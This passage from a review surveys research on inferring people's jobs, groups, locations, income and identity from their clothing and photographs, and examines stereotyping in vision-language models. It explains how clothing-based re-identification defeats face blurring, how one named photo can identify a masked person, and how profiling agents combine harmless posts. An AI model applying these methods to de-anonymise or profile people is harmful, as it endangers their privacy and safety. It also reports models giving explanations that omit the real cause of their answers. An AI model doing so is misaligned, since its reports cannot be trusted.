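- Functional validity is the correlation between the wearer's actual state and what observers conclude.

*Clothing and People* gives the example of observers who judge how extroverted someone is from an athletic outfit. The observers may all agree, which makes representational validity high. But if extroverts don't wear athletic outfits more than other people do, ecological validity is low and the shared judgment is mistaken. The paper proposes experiments to measure these correlations and reports no results of its own, but the distinction is useful for judging other studies, because a classifier trained on observers' labels learns to predict their judgments, which reflects only representational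 validity.

### Occupation

In *Predicting Occupation via Human Clothing and Contexts* (2011), Song, Wang and colleagues tried to predict people's jobs from more than 5,000 photographs covering 20 occupations. Their program compared image patches around the head, torso and shoulders, and used the background where possible. They concluded that occupation was "reasonably predictable", but the method needed people to face the camera almost directly.

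Shao, Li and Fu (2013), in *What Do You Do?*, tested the same method on a harder collection of more than 7,000 photographs of people in 14 occupations, many showing several people in varied poses. They also built their own system, which first estimated simple attributes for each person, such as "helmet", "apron" or "striped". It then chose the occupations of everyone in the picture together, because some jobs tend to appear side by side. For example, a person standing next to a seated customer is more likely to be a waiter.

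The background alone gave a mean average precision of 15.4 out of 100. Song and colleagues' method reached 35.0 and the new system 41.1. If the new system considered each person separately, it reached 38.1, so the other people in the picture added three points. The averages hide large differences between occupations:

| Occupation | Background only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 31.5 | 75.1 |
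| Football player | 28.8 | 60.5 |
| Lawyer | 31.7 | 59.4 |
| Doctor | 9.6 | 49.7 |
| Chef | 10.3 | 43.8 |
| Clergy | 10.8 | 36.9 |
| Police officer | 9.1 | 24.1 |
| Teacher | 7.8 | 15.7 |

The system did best on soldiers, which makes sense because camouflage is distinctive and soldiers often appear in groups. It did worst on teachers because, as Shao and colleagues note, they have no particular way of dressing. More surprisingly, it did far better on lawyers than on police officers, even though lawyers have no uniform in most countries. Photographs of lawyers nearly always show them facing the camera, and the background alone was more informative for lawyers than for any other occupation. The system may have learned to recognise the type of portrait that law firms put on their websites, in which case it would miss lawyers photographed in other settings.

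Even these modest scores come from favourable conditions. The researchers chose the 14 occupations from a list of more than 200 because people can recognise them by sight, mainly from hats and uniforms. They found the photographs by searching the web for each occupation's name. A picture labelled "doctor" is therefore one that a search engine returned for that word and the team considered suitable, and it could easily show a model with a stethoscope. Also, most people either don't wear a uniform for work or take it off before going anywhere a friend might photograph them.

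Current VLMs can almost certainly recognise more uniforms than these systems, which are more than a decade old. But the main tests of VLMs don't isolate what clothing contributes. The Reddit pictures in VIP mostly show no people, and VISPR's labels for occupation and religion record only what annotators could see. A proper test would need photographs, with the background hidden, of people who had confirmed their job, faith or income.

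### Social groups

The French sociologist Michel Maffesoli coined the term "urban tribes" in 1985 for subcultures whose members share interests and dress alike, such as punks, goths and surfers. In *Urban Tribes* (2012), Murillo, Kwak and colleagues tested whether a program could recognise these subcultures from party pictures and other group photographs.

The researchers collected 340 photographs but had no list of tribes to sort them into, so two team members looked at random pairs of pictures and judged whether the people in one seemed likely to socialise with the people in the other. They counted only obvious cases as a yes. A program then linked the pictures through these answers, so that if A went with B and B went with C, all three ended up in the same category. This gave 14 categories containing only 65 pictures in total.

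The best version of the classifier put 51% of the pictures in the right category, compared with 7% for guessing. It used people's faces, heads and torsos as well as the scene. A version without the scene reached 46%, and one that used only the scene reached 16%.

These figures measure agreement with two people's impressions, and the categories are odd. One consists of two pictures that were too dark, and the classifier did very well on it, presumably because darkness is easy to detect. Another is "Japanese girls", which describes sex and apparent nationality, and shows how easily a classifier of "style" can become a classifier of ethnicity.

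A year later, the same group published a better dataset in *From Bikers to Surfers* (Kwak, Murillo and colleagues, 2013). It covered eight subcultures from a Wikipedia list, plus formal events, dance clubs and casual pubs, with about 100 pictures per category collected through web searches. The best classifier was right 46% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. Using clothing and other features of the people gave 40% accuracy, and using the scene alone gave 37%.

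The scene was almost as informative as the people, perhaps partly because of the researchers' search terms. These included "biker bar", so some pictures may have been labelled "biker" because of the bar. Someone who went there once would get the same label as a regular. The classifier also often confused bikers with country music fans, and it labelled some pictures of goths as hipsters every time it classified them.

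*Bikers Are like Tobacco Shops, Formal Dressers Are like Suits* (2015) used a deep network to raise the accuracy on these groups from 46% to 71%. The network was first trained to name the objects in ImageNet, then trained further on the tribes. The study also examined which ImageNet categories the network associated with each group. It associated formal dressers with suits, but one of the categories that best indicated bikers was a type of lizard. The network was evidently identifying bikers by some visual pattern, perhaps a texture, rather than by any understanding of what a biker is.

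At 71% accuracy, the network was much better at predicting which search term had produced a picture, but this improvement does not make the labels more reliable. None of these studies asked the people in the pictures whether they would call themselves goths or bikers.

### Styles across cities

*StreetStyle* avoids part of this problem because it makes claims about places, and the researchers knew where each photograph was taken. They sampled 44 large cities on six continents and looked for clusters that were common in some cities and rare elsewhere:

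- Headscarves were common in Jakarta and Cairo, among other places.
- The gele, a Nigerian head-tie, was highly distinctive of Lagos.
- Yellow football shirts were concentrated in Bogotá during the World Cup.
- Black polo shirts worn with glasses were much more common in cities on the Indian subcontinent than elsewhere.
- Blue collared shirts, plaid shirts and black T-shirts appeared all over the world throughout the year.

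Clothing can help show where a photograph was taken, and sometimes when. White clothing was most common around September and black clothing around January, and the pattern was reversed in the Southern Hemisphere. Red clothing became more common around Halloween, Christmas (partly because of Santa hats) and, in China, the Chinese New Year.

Clothing is weaker evidence of where a person is from than these results might suggest. A gele points to Lagos in this dataset partly because Lagos is the only Nigerian city in it. In an ordinary collection, the same head-tie could come from a wedding in Ibadan or Houston. A style can also be distinctive of a city without being typical of it, since most people in Lagos may be wearing something else when a friend takes their picture. Even when clothing correctly identifies where a photograph was taken, the wearer may be from somewhere else, since tourists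 in Bogotá also buy yellow shirts.

Matzen and colleagues note that their data leaves some people out. Some countries block Instagram, people of some ages use it less, and customs differ on who may photograph whom. Nobody had tested whether their face and body detectors worked equally well for everyone. If the face detector missed people whose clothing covers part of the face, for instance, the map would show too little of that clothing.

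### Following someone whose face is hidden

Person re-identification means recognising that two images show the same person, without necessarily knowing the person's name. An operator supplies a picture of someone, called the query, and the program ranks a gallery of pictures, usually from other cameras, by how closely they resemble it. Researchers mostly report two scores. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked picture shows the right person. Mean average precision also depends on how high the person's other pictures rank.

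In one study, blurring faces made this only slightly harder. Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020), in *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, tested six models on five datasets, most of them from surveillance cameras on campuses and in an airport. A program found the faces and blurred them heavily. On average, mean average precision fell from 58.1 to 56.7, and rank-1 accuracy fell from 66.7% to 65.5%. When the researchers also trained the models on blurred pictures, about half of the loss disappeared.

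The researchers present this as good news because they can blur the faces in a dataset before sharing it and still do their work. It also means that blurring gives the people in the footage almost no protection against being followed. The blurring was incomplete, since the face detector missed roughly one face in ten on several of the datasets. But the more important reason it had little effect is probably that faces in surveillance footage are small, often turned away and seldom sharp, so the models were already relying on clothes, bags, hair and build. Commercial tools such as Veritone Track also follow people by features other than the face.

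### When many people dress alike

If models rely on clothing, they should do worse where people dress similarly. Most re-identification datasets show Western or East Asian fashion. For *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire*, Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues (2024) recorded about 500 hours of video of 1,847 people at a university, two shops, a mosque and the Arbaeen procession in Iraq. Many of the women wear a hijab, and most people wear black during the religious ceremonies.

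The researchers trained two leading models on the new dataset and tested them on later footage. The better of the two, CLIP-ReID, did much worse at finding the right person than it does on older datasets:

| Dataset | Rank-1 accuracy | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Market1501 (China) | 95.2% | 89.7 |
| DukeMTMC (United States) | 90.6% | 82.8 |
| MSMT17 (location unknown) | 88.8% | 73.3 |
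| DESTRE-P (India and Portugal) | 86.9% | 43.0 |
| Modest attire (Iran and Iraq) | 61.4% | 51.6 |

Clothing is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The team deliberately included awkward camera angles, sudden changes of light and cameras of varying quality, which make matching harder whatever people wear. Comparing men and women in the same footage is more informative. CLIP-ReID ranked the right person first for 68.3% of the pictures of men and 45.6% of the pictures of women. The dataset has more than twice as many men, but the gap remained when the researchers trained the model on equal numbers of men and women.

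Similar clothes explain only part of this gap. The researchers sorted the query pictures by how many of 18 body points a pose-estimation program could find. It found fewer than half of the points in 42% of the pictures of women, compared with 4% of the pictures of men. Loose clothing hides joints, which is also why parsing fails on long dresses, but the women may have stood behind other people more often too.

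A model's training data mattered even more than the wearer's sex. When CLIP-ReID was trained only on Market1501, it ranked the right person first for 12.1% of the queries in the new dataset. Training on the new footage raised this to 61.4%. So a woman in a hijab may be fairly hard to follow with a system trained on foreign footage, but only until somebody trains one on local footage.

An operator also usually has more than one picture of a person. When the researchers gave CLIP-ReID several pictures of each person and combined the results by voting, the right person was among the top five candidates for 96.2% of the queries, up from 72.5%. Rank-1 accuracy fell slightly, to 57.4%. Someone willing to look through five candidates would therefore nearly always see the right person, along with several people who dress like them.

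Faces again contributed little, since blurring them barely lowered the scores. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues also compared CLIP-ReID with a face recognition model on pictures where the face was clearly visible. CLIP-ReID did better, and combining the two was slightly worse than using CLIP-ReID alone. These results apply to surveillance footage. A sharp portrait would give a face recognition model far more detail to use.

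### When people change clothes

Clothing can link two pictures of a person only if they are wearing the same thing in both. Many re-identification datasets make this likely. For the airport dataset that Dietlmeier's team used, for example, cameras recorded from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., and few travellers change clothes between check-in and the gate.

The clearest figures on recognizing people across days come from personal photographs. In *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media*, Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2016) used Flickr albums in which annotators had marked the same people repeatedly. They imagined a social network where friends have tagged about ten pictures of each person, and tested how well a program could identify the people in the untagged ones. The program chose among about 600 people, using the head, the body and the scene.

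| Tagged and untagged pictures | Heads visible | All heads blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly from the same event | 86.4% | 71.3% |
| From different days | 51.1% | 23.9% |

At a single event, such as a wedding, blacking out every head lowered the program's accuracy by only 15 percentage points. Guests wear the same clothes all day, so one tagged picture of someone in a green dress is enough to find the wearer in other pictures. When the photos were taken on different days, the program identified fewer than a quarter of the people whose heads were blacked out. This was still 12 times better than always naming the person who appears most often. The program may have used build, a favourite jacket or a familiar living room.

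These numbers probably overstate the effect of changing clothes, because the place, the light and people's poses also change between days. Recognition was more accurate for people with blacked-out heads and tagged pictures from the same event (71.3%) than for people with visible heads and no tagged pictures from that event (51.1%). Oh and colleagues therefore thought it better to avoid tags than to hide one's head. Face recognition has improved greatly since 2016, so leaving a face visible is much riskier now than it was then.

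Hiding the head in only one picture protects a person even less. The program compared the pictures within each album, so it could match the outfit below a blacked-out head to the same outfit in a picture with the head visible, then identify the person from that picture. In preliminary tests on pictures from different days, this raised its accuracy for a single hidden head from 15% to 39%. Even with an average of only 1.25 tagged pictures per person, the program was right 56.8% of the time at the same event and 31.9% on different days when heads were visible.

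Newer networks would probably lose less accuracy when people change clothes, but the more recent results described here don't show how much less. For example, the modest-attire dataset has both summer and winter clothing, but the reported results don't include separate scores for people who appear in both.

### From a match to a name

Re-identification finds pictures that seem to show the same person, but most of these systems do not establish who that person is. If the gallery contains only footage from a shopping centre, the operator learns only that the person in the red coat went from the bakery to the car park. It is also less clear than with face recognition whether laws on biometric data apply, since people can change their clothes.

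Clothing can link pictures of the same person, but the person's name has to come from another source. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, friends had supplied the names by tagging the pictures. In a shop, the name could come from a loyalty card used at the till, and at a conference from a badge that is legible in one frame. Every matched picture can then be labelled with that name, including those in which the face is hidden. Someone who covers their face at a demonstration could therefore be identified from a single named picture of them in the same outfit.

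A wrong match also attaches the name to the wrong person. A program that ranks a gallery always puts someone at the top, even if the person in the query isn't in the gallery. In a real search, that person may well be absent, and the top result is then a stranger in similar clothes. The modest-attire benchmark does not measure how often this would mislead an operator, because everyone in its queries also appears in its gallery.

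## When is the inference evidence, and when is it a stereotype?

A model can score well on a test of private attributes by learning what annotators assume, and labels based on appearance can't show whether those assumptions are true. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025), which tests ways of protecting photographs from VLMs, compared a GPT model's labels for eight attributes with those of human annotators. The labels agreed closely, with an average F1 score of 0.87. Scores ranged from 0.80 for both sex and marital status to 0.94 for income, although photographs rarely show directly what a person earns. GPT and the annotators evidently share an idea of what a high income looks like, but the comparison doesn't include anyone's actual income.

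A low score doesn't prove that a model is wrong. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* found that for some attributes, disagreements between VLMs and human annotators often came from the annotators' mistakes or from related attributes in the picture.

An inference is based on evidence if the cue is more common among people who have the attribute than among those who don't, and if the conclusion is no more confident than that difference justifies. An inference that follows a common belief about a group, regardless of how well the facts support it, is based on a stereotype. Many inferences combine the two. For example, people in worn-out clothes may be poorer on average, but a model may still exaggerate how much poorer they are.

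### Truth and perceived truth

Some personality research measured both what people said about themselves and what others thought of them, which allows a rare direct comparison. *Deep Inference of Personality Traits by Integrating Image and Word Use* (2018) describes a dataset of 300 Flickr users, each of whom had marked 200 pictures as favourites. The users filled in a questionnaire about their own personality. Twelve assessors then rated each user's personality from the user's favourites.

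*What your Facebook Profile Picture Reveals about your Personality* (2017) used a neural network to predict, from the same pictures, both the assessors' ratings of users' personalities and the users' ratings of themselves. The network's average accuracy was 65% for the assessors' ratings but only 54% for the users' own. The assessors had formed their impressions from those pictures, while the users drew on everything they knew about themselves. Favourite pictures mainly reveal what strangers will think of someone's personality, though the 65% figure alone could be misread as showing that they reveal the personality itself.

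*First Impressions* (2018), a survey of this research, distinguishes "real" personality, as measured by questionnaires, from "apparent" personality, as judged by onlookers. The word "real" slightly overstates the accuracy of questionnaires, since people can misjudge or flatter themselves. But for facts such as occupation or religion, a person's own answer is usually far more reliable than an onlooker's.

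Collecting people's own answers about themselves takes money and consent. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) present 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who agreed to this use of their pictures and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Xiang and colleagues point out that most earlier work on fairness lacked self-reported labels, so researchers guessed race and gender from the images. They warn that such guesses can entrench stereotypes and make later results less valid.

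### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can find out whether a particular cue changes a model's answer even when they don't know the true answer. Ordinary photographs are poorly suited to this because cues tend to appear together. People in suits are often in offices, so if a model predicts that they earn more, the reason could be the suit, the office or something else.

The counterfactual method separates these possibilities. A researcher changes one detail of a photograph, asks the model the same question about both versions, and compares the answers. If the model calls someone "wealthy" in 6 of 12 trials with the original and in 9 of 12 after an edit adds a suit, the suit has raised the rate of that answer by 25 percentage points.

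Editing a cue in a photo measures the cue's effect on the model, but it doesn't establish whether that effect is justified. If people in suits do earn more on average, a model estimating income should take the suit into account. The edit can reveal an error only if the correct answer stays the same afterward. The method also depends on the quality of the edit, since an image generator that adds a suit may also change the lighting or the person's posture.

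### Clothes and social judgments

*StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) tested which visible cues drive a model's judgments of people. The researchers generated 500 artificial faces and edited one feature at a time, such as glasses, facial hair or style of dress. This produced about 25,000 images, of which they used 15,726. Six open VLMs had to describe each person by choosing one option from each of 25 opposing pairs, such as "wealthy" or "poor" and "honest" or "fraudulent". The researchers repeated each question 12 times with different random seeds and option orders.

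Clothing had the largest effect of any type of cue. About 15 of the 34 cues tested accounted for nearly 80% of the total shift, which Kolli and colleagues interpret as bias concentrated in a few cues. The concentration is fairly mild, since 15 cues would account for 44% of the shift if all 34 were equally strong.

The size of the clothing effect is uncertain because the edited pictures with new clothes showed the whole body, while the originals showed only the head and shoulders. The models judged people more favourably in nearly every style, even casual clothes, so the wider view alone may have helped. Comparing one style with another avoids this problem. On young faces, business clothes raised the share of favourable answers by 8.5 percentage points and streetwear lowered it by 6.7. Among thin people, business clothes raised it by 9.4 points and worn-out clothes lowered it by 18.2.

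Averaged over all the edits, the models' answers shifted most towards "stylish" (24 points) and "wealthy" (11 points), while their answers about honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness hardly moved. This is some evidence against the idea that models simply rate well-dressed people higher on everything.

The answers about wealth can't be checked, because the people don't exist. The prompt told the models that there was no correct answer, and they had to choose one of the two descriptions. The results therefore show which way a model leans when it has to choose, and it might not make a judgment unprompted. The lean also varies between models, with clothing shifting the answers of Google's Gemma 4 only half as much as those of the older Gemma 3.

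### The same photograph with a different face

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that changes people's faces while keeping their clothing and background nearly the same. The researchers took 48 real photographs of chief executives, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. They used an image editor to give each person ten different faces, one for each combination of five racial groups and two sexes, producing 480 pictures. The edits also changed other parts of the photographs slightly, but the average change was more than six times as large inside the face as outside it.

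In the first task, models saw two versions of a photograph and had to choose who seemed to earn more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same group more than 90% of the time in 79% of the 45 possible pairings of the ten groups, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 71%. The models often favoured white men and rarely chose Black women. When asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching on the street, they tended to choose women.

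These figures are not enough to show strong prejudice, because the task measures how well models predict perceived truth, not whether they rely on stereotypes. The instructions told the models to approximate how people in society might judge others, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes". A model that doesn't use race in its own estimates of income could still pick the white man because it predicts that most people would.

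A forced choice also exaggerates small differences. Suppose one group earns more than another in 55% of comparisons. A model that always picks the more likely answer will choose that group every time, although it will be wrong 45% of the time.

In the second task, models were asked directly what salary the person in a single picture earned. They generally chose higher salary bands for men than for women, and mostly higher ones for white people than for others. On education, GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 favoured women, while Alibaba's Qwen3-VL favoured men. Chen and colleagues also tested Gemini on an older collection of ordinary photographs, in which clothing and setting vary. Its salary answers for Black people differed from its overall pattern about five times as much on these photographs as on the edited pictures. Clothes and settings may therefore account for much of the racial difference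 on ordinary photographs, though the two collections also show different people.

The third task comes closest to a real decision. Models received a picture and a short biography of a job applicant and recommended a salary. The biography was the same for all ten faces, so a consistent difference in salary between faces has no good justification. Race had a clear overall effect on Llama 3.2's recommendations (p < 0.001), but its overall effect was not statistically significant for GPT-5 (p = 0.055) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (p = 0.47). Sex had no significant overall effect for any model.

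A test across all jobs can miss effects that run in opposite directions in different jobs. Gemini's recommendations varied significantly with race for cooks, nurses and teachers, and GPT-5's did for doctors. Still, faces affected both models' outputs much less consistently here than in the first task, possibly because a biography gives better evidence.

### A new person in the same place

Geolocation allows a stricter test, because adding a person to a photograph doesn't change where it was taken. *GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) started with 329 real photographs with known coordinates, 47 from each of seven parts of the world. An image editor then made versions of each with a person added to the foreground, varying the person's apparent race, sex and clothing. Including the originals, the dataset has 9,541 images.

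All seven systems located the edited photographs less accurately than the originals. GeoCLIP, a specialised system, placed 81.9% of the originals within 2,500 km of the true location, but only 55.3% of the edited ones. GLM-4.1V, a general-purpose VLM, fell from 82.8% to 69.2%. The guesses often moved towards the region associated with the new person's apparent race. Among photographs that a system had originally placed outside that region, the guess moved into it at least 28% of the time for the specialised systems and 16% to 24% of the time for the VLMs. Some of these guesses probably landed there by chance, since the regions are large and any change to a photograph can move the guess.

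A person in the foreground also hides part of the scene, so Niccoli and colleagues ran a control. They blacked out the person in each edited photograph and blacked out an area of the same shape in the original. GeoCLIP then did almost equally well on both, with 72.7% and 73.4%. Using this control and a test with blurred faces, they divided its loss of 26.6 percentage points into four parts:

- 8.5 points because the person covered part of the scene
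- 0.7 points because the editor had altered the background
- 8.4 points because of the face
- 9.0 points because of other things about the person, such as clothing

The last part may include some general distraction from having any person in the picture.

To isolate the effect of clothing, the researchers compared people in clothes stereotypically associated with their group to people whose clothing they left unspecified. They also measured how much accuracy GeoCLIP regained when they blurred the faces. The table gives both changes in percentage points.

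| Apparent group of the added person | Effect of associated clothing | Effect of blurring the face |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −15.5 | +8.8 |
| East Asian | −10.6 | +9.2 |
| Southeast Asian | −9.0 | +7.9 |
| Latino | −5.4 | +11.7 |
| Indian | −3.6 | +8.8 |
| White | −1.6 | +1.7 |
| Middle Eastern | +0.4 | +10.7 |

The clothing figures are probably too low for some groups, because the image editor sometimes produced traditional dress without being prompted to. But they show that much of the effect remains when a face is blurred. They also suggest that geolocation systems succeed on ordinary photographs partly by guessing where the people in them are from, which fails when those people are on holiday or have emigrated.

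### Explanations that leave out the reason

*How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) tested whether asking a model to explain itself reveals stereotyping. The study used 420 closely cropped photographs of faces, 30 for each combination of seven racial groups and two sexes. Five small open vision language models had to pick an occupation for each person from a list of 32, including "criminal". The researchers did not know anyone's real occupation, so they could only compare the guesses between groups.

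The models tended to label women "homemaker" or "social worker" and men "business owner" or "criminal". When they also had to give a reason, the pattern weakened somewhat but remained. The highest count for "criminal", for example, fell from eight to five. With numbers this small, the drop could easily be due to chance.

The models' reasons are more informative. One model labeled a man as probably an engineer and a woman as probably a homemaker, and gave smiling as the reason for both. The smile cannot explain the different answers, so they must have depended on something the model didn't mention, most likely the person's sex. Two models gave a turban as a reason, one for "criminal" and the other for "homemaker". In other cases the reason was sound, as when a model suggested "musician" for someone speaking into a microphone.

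These models are far weaker than current ones, and the prompt required an answer "despite the limited context". A better model might refuse to guess a job from a face. But the smile shows why a plausible explanation doesn't rule out stereotyping. A more reliable check is to change the person's sex in the picture, keep the smile the same and see whether the answer changes.

### What people notice first

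The explanations in this test frequently mentioned turbans, hijabs and bindis but rarely mentioned comparable features of people from other groups. Human observers also give such clothing a lot of weight. In *Generalized People Diversity*, Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024) showed annotators three photographs at a time and asked which person differed most from the other two. In 12 sets with one woman in a hijab and two people in Western clothes, they consistently chose the woman in the hijab.

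Two more sets compared the hijab with skin tone. Each showed two women with the same skin tone, one wearing a hijab, and a third woman with a different skin tone and no hijab. Three of four annotators chose the woman in the hijab in the first set, and all four did in the second. The annotators came from a pool of only eight people in Brazil, India, Ghana and the Philippines, so the result may not generalize, especially to places where most women wear a hijab.

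A cue can stand out without being informative. A hijab is good evidence of a woman's religion but very weak evidence of her job, and a model that gives it a lot of weight may use it to infer both. A system trained on human judgments can also learn this emphasis. Srinivasan and colleagues trained one on 30,000 sets of three photographs to rank pictures by how different the people in them seem. Of the five methods they compared on two sets that each included a woman in a hijab, only this one ranked her as most different both times, as the annotators had.

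### Cues that carry real information

This system has a good purpose, which is to make image searches show a wider range of people. When someone searches for "bride", it moves pictures of a bride in traditional Chinese dress and a bride in a wheelchair up the results. Annotators judged its results more diverse than those of a method that considered only skin tone and gender. A model that ignored clothing and wheelchairs to avoid stereotypes could not move these pictures up, and it would be less useful to a blind person who wants to know whether the stranger at the door is wearing a police uniform.

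Some less obvious inferences are accurate too. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how well VLMs and 60 human participants could guess information about 58 people in China from 508 of their everyday videos. The models were more accurate on every attribute, so they must have used some real information and not just repeated common assumptions. However, each person supplied about nine videos on average, so the sample is much smaller than it looks. A video also contains more evidence than a photograph.

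Even here, accurate guesses didn't come with accurate explanations. The models often cited mobile phones as important evidence, but phones are so common that they made the guesses worse. The explanations closely matched what had affected the answer for some attributes, such as gender, but only weakly for others.

A description can remain largely useful when a model includes only what is visible and leaves out conclusions about the person. "A woman in a hijab holding a microphone" helps someone who can't see the picture, without guessing at her income or politics. The line between description and inference isn't always sharp, since calling a jacket a police uniform is already a small inference. But that inference is about the jacket, and a viewer can check it against the picture.

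### Why a wrong answer can do as much harm

People act on what they believe about someone, so a false belief can have the same consequences as a true one. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a program that wrongly labels a man gay puts him in danger from the police. An employer who takes a loose dress for a sign of pregnancy may reject the applicant whether or not she is pregnant.

A wrong inference can be harder to deal with than a correct one. Someone who isn't ill has no reason to hide signs of illness, and may have to show an insurer their medical records to correct the mistake, giving up the privacy the inference seemed to threaten. Xiang and colleagues add that inaccurate guesses about race or gender can cause psychological harm.

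The best-known dispute about such inferences concerns a 2017 study by Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, who claimed that a program could infer sexual orientation from pictures of faces. Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation* describes a reanalysis in which three critics found that a handful of yes-or-no questions about how people present themselves worked almost as well as the program. If the program relied on self-presentation, it had learned habits that differ between places and generations. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object that studies of this kind remove the context from something inherently social. A pattern in one collection of photographs may not hold for a person from another country.

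### From a group to one person

Even a pattern that holds for a group may not hold for each person in it. The base-rate calculation showed that when an attribute is rare, most of the people a program flags may not have it, but the problem remains when the attribute is common. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of people who dress in a certain way have low incomes. A model that labels all of them "low income" is right 70% of the time, which may be good enough to estimate how many poor people live in a city. But the label is based only on what is true of most people who dress that way, so it can't show whether a particular person is in the 70% or the 30%.

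The errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. A well-paid person who likes worn-out clothes gets the wrong label every time, and a second photograph in similar clothes seems to confirm it. If the errors were random, someone misjudged by one employer's software would probably do better with the next, but switching to another model may not help much. In Chen and colleagues' income comparisons, four models ranked the groups in broadly similar ways, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.91. Kolli and colleagues also found that their six models agreed more on which cues matter than on how much they matter.

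## What changes when cues and photographs are combined?

Most photographs contain several cues, and most people who post photographs post more than one. Cues can support the same conclusion, as when scrubs and a lanyard both suggest a health worker. They can also support different conclusions that together fit very few people. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* starts from a well-known database example of this, described by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. Thousands of Americans share any given birth date, and many share a postcode, but postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of the US population.

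### Scoring the cues in one image

Orekondy and colleagues scored a photograph by its single most sensitive attribute. They asked 305 people how violated they would feel, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), if they accidentally shared each kind of information. For a given user, the risk of a photograph is:

risk = the largest value of (y × u) over all attributes

Here y is the classifier's score for an attribute, from 0 to 1, and u is the user's rating of that attribute. The rule allows for differences between people, some of whom were especially concerned about revealing their religion or politics, but the risk depends only on the cue with the highest value. If someone rates landmarks 3, hobbies 2 and dates 2, a photograph that certainly shows all three has a risk of 3, the same as one that certainly shows only the landmark.

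In March 2026, *Rethinking Visual Privacy* proposed a different method, the Compositional Privacy Risk Taxonomy (CPRT). It sorts 22 attributes into four levels and gives each level a weight:

| Level | Weight | Attributes | What the level covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 3 | Facts that identify someone on their own, such as a recognisable face or a passport number |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | Sensitive facts, such as a diagnosis, and weaker identifiers, such as a first name |
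| 3 | 5 | 5 | Age, sex, location clues, activities and lifestyle |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | Usually harmless context, such as belongings or people in the background |

The raw score is the sum of the weights of all the attributes in the image. Suppose one photograph shows someone's approximate age, sex and favourite sport, with their car and a crowd behind them. It has three level-3 attributes and two level-4 attributes, so its raw score is 3 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 17. A second photograph shows only a prescription on a table, which is a single level-2 attribute, so its raw score is 30.

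A formula then converts the raw score to a scale from 0 to 1. The image's most serious attribute determines its range on that scale, and the raw score determines its position within the range. Images whose most serious attribute is at level 3 have raw scores from 5 to 29 and final scores between 0.292 and 0.514. The first photograph gets 0.292 + 0.222 × √((17 − 5) / (29 − 5)), or about 0.45. The prescription gets 0.514, the lowest final score at level 2.

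### Whether the score captures combinations

The researchers chose the weights so that one attribute always outweighs all the attributes at lower levels combined, not to estimate harm. The nine attributes at levels 3 and 4 add up to 29, while a single level 2 attribute has a weight of 30. The 19 attributes below level 1 add up to 329, while a single level 1 attribute has a weight of 330.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument of *Rethinking Visual Privacy* that harmless details can combine into a severe violation. A first name on a football shirt is a level-2 attribute. A photograph of that shirt on a chair therefore has a higher raw score than one that reveals its owner's age, sex, whereabouts, hobbies and habits, along with everything at level 4. (The conversion formula then gives both photographs exactly 0.514, although the higher level is supposed to score strictly higher.)

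Sweeney's example of postcode, birth date and sex doesn't fit the scheme well either. The description of level 3 uses it to illustrate details that identify people only in combination, but the list of questions for labelling images puts birth dates in level 2. The three details together get a raw score of 15 if birth date is level 3 and 40 if it is level 2. A recognisable face gets 330, although the three details together also identify most people.

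CPRT still improves on the VISPR rule, because three cues at the same level score higher than one. A fixed order of levels also suits some uses, such as a filter that must catch every passport no matter what else is in the picture. But each attribute adds the same amount to the raw score regardless of which others are present, so the score cannot represent a combination that reveals more than its parts. The researchers acknowledge that some combinations may be more revealing than their method assumes.

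The labels are least reliable at level 3, where combinations matter most. Two VLMs labelled the 6,736 images. People who checked 65 of them agreed with each other on 94.5% of the level-2 answers and 80% of the level-3 answers. At level 3, the models agreed with people, and with each other, only 57% to 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if yes-or-no questions were answered by coin toss.

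The "correct" severity of each image was calculated from these labels with a formula, and nobody rated it directly. Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct level for 40% of the images without guidance and for 70% when given the taxonomy. The researchers conclude that models underestimate risks that arise from combinations, but the models may instead have been using a different severity scale until they were given this one.

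In a further test, the researchers told Gemini to assume that all faces were perfectly anonymised. It then often rated the severity of medical scenes close to zero, on the grounds that nothing linked them to a person. The researchers count this as a mistake. The rating is defensible for a single image, but there is a risk that another photograph may link the scene to a person.

### An album of four harmless photographs

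Programs that combine photographs usually work in steps, because VLMs tend to miss details when given a whole album at once. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program, HolmesEye, and *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes another, Argus. Both are agents, meaning that language models decide during the task what to examine next.

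Both agents first note what each picture shows, then propose hypotheses about the person, check them against other pictures, and merge the results into a profile. HolmesEye compares pictures in groups of three and asks a follow-up question if a fact is missing. Argus keeps a list of unproven hypotheses and returns to them when a later post provides new evidence.

Suppose that someone has posted these four pictures under a pseudonym:

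| Photograph | What it may suggest | How that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A bowl of cereal next to an oven clock showing 17:10 | The person works nights | They like cereal for dinner, or the clock is wrong |
| White clogs drying on a radiator | The person works in a hospital | They are a chef, or find clogs comfortable |
| A cake with the number 34 on it, in front of the same oven | The person is 34 | The cake is for someone else |
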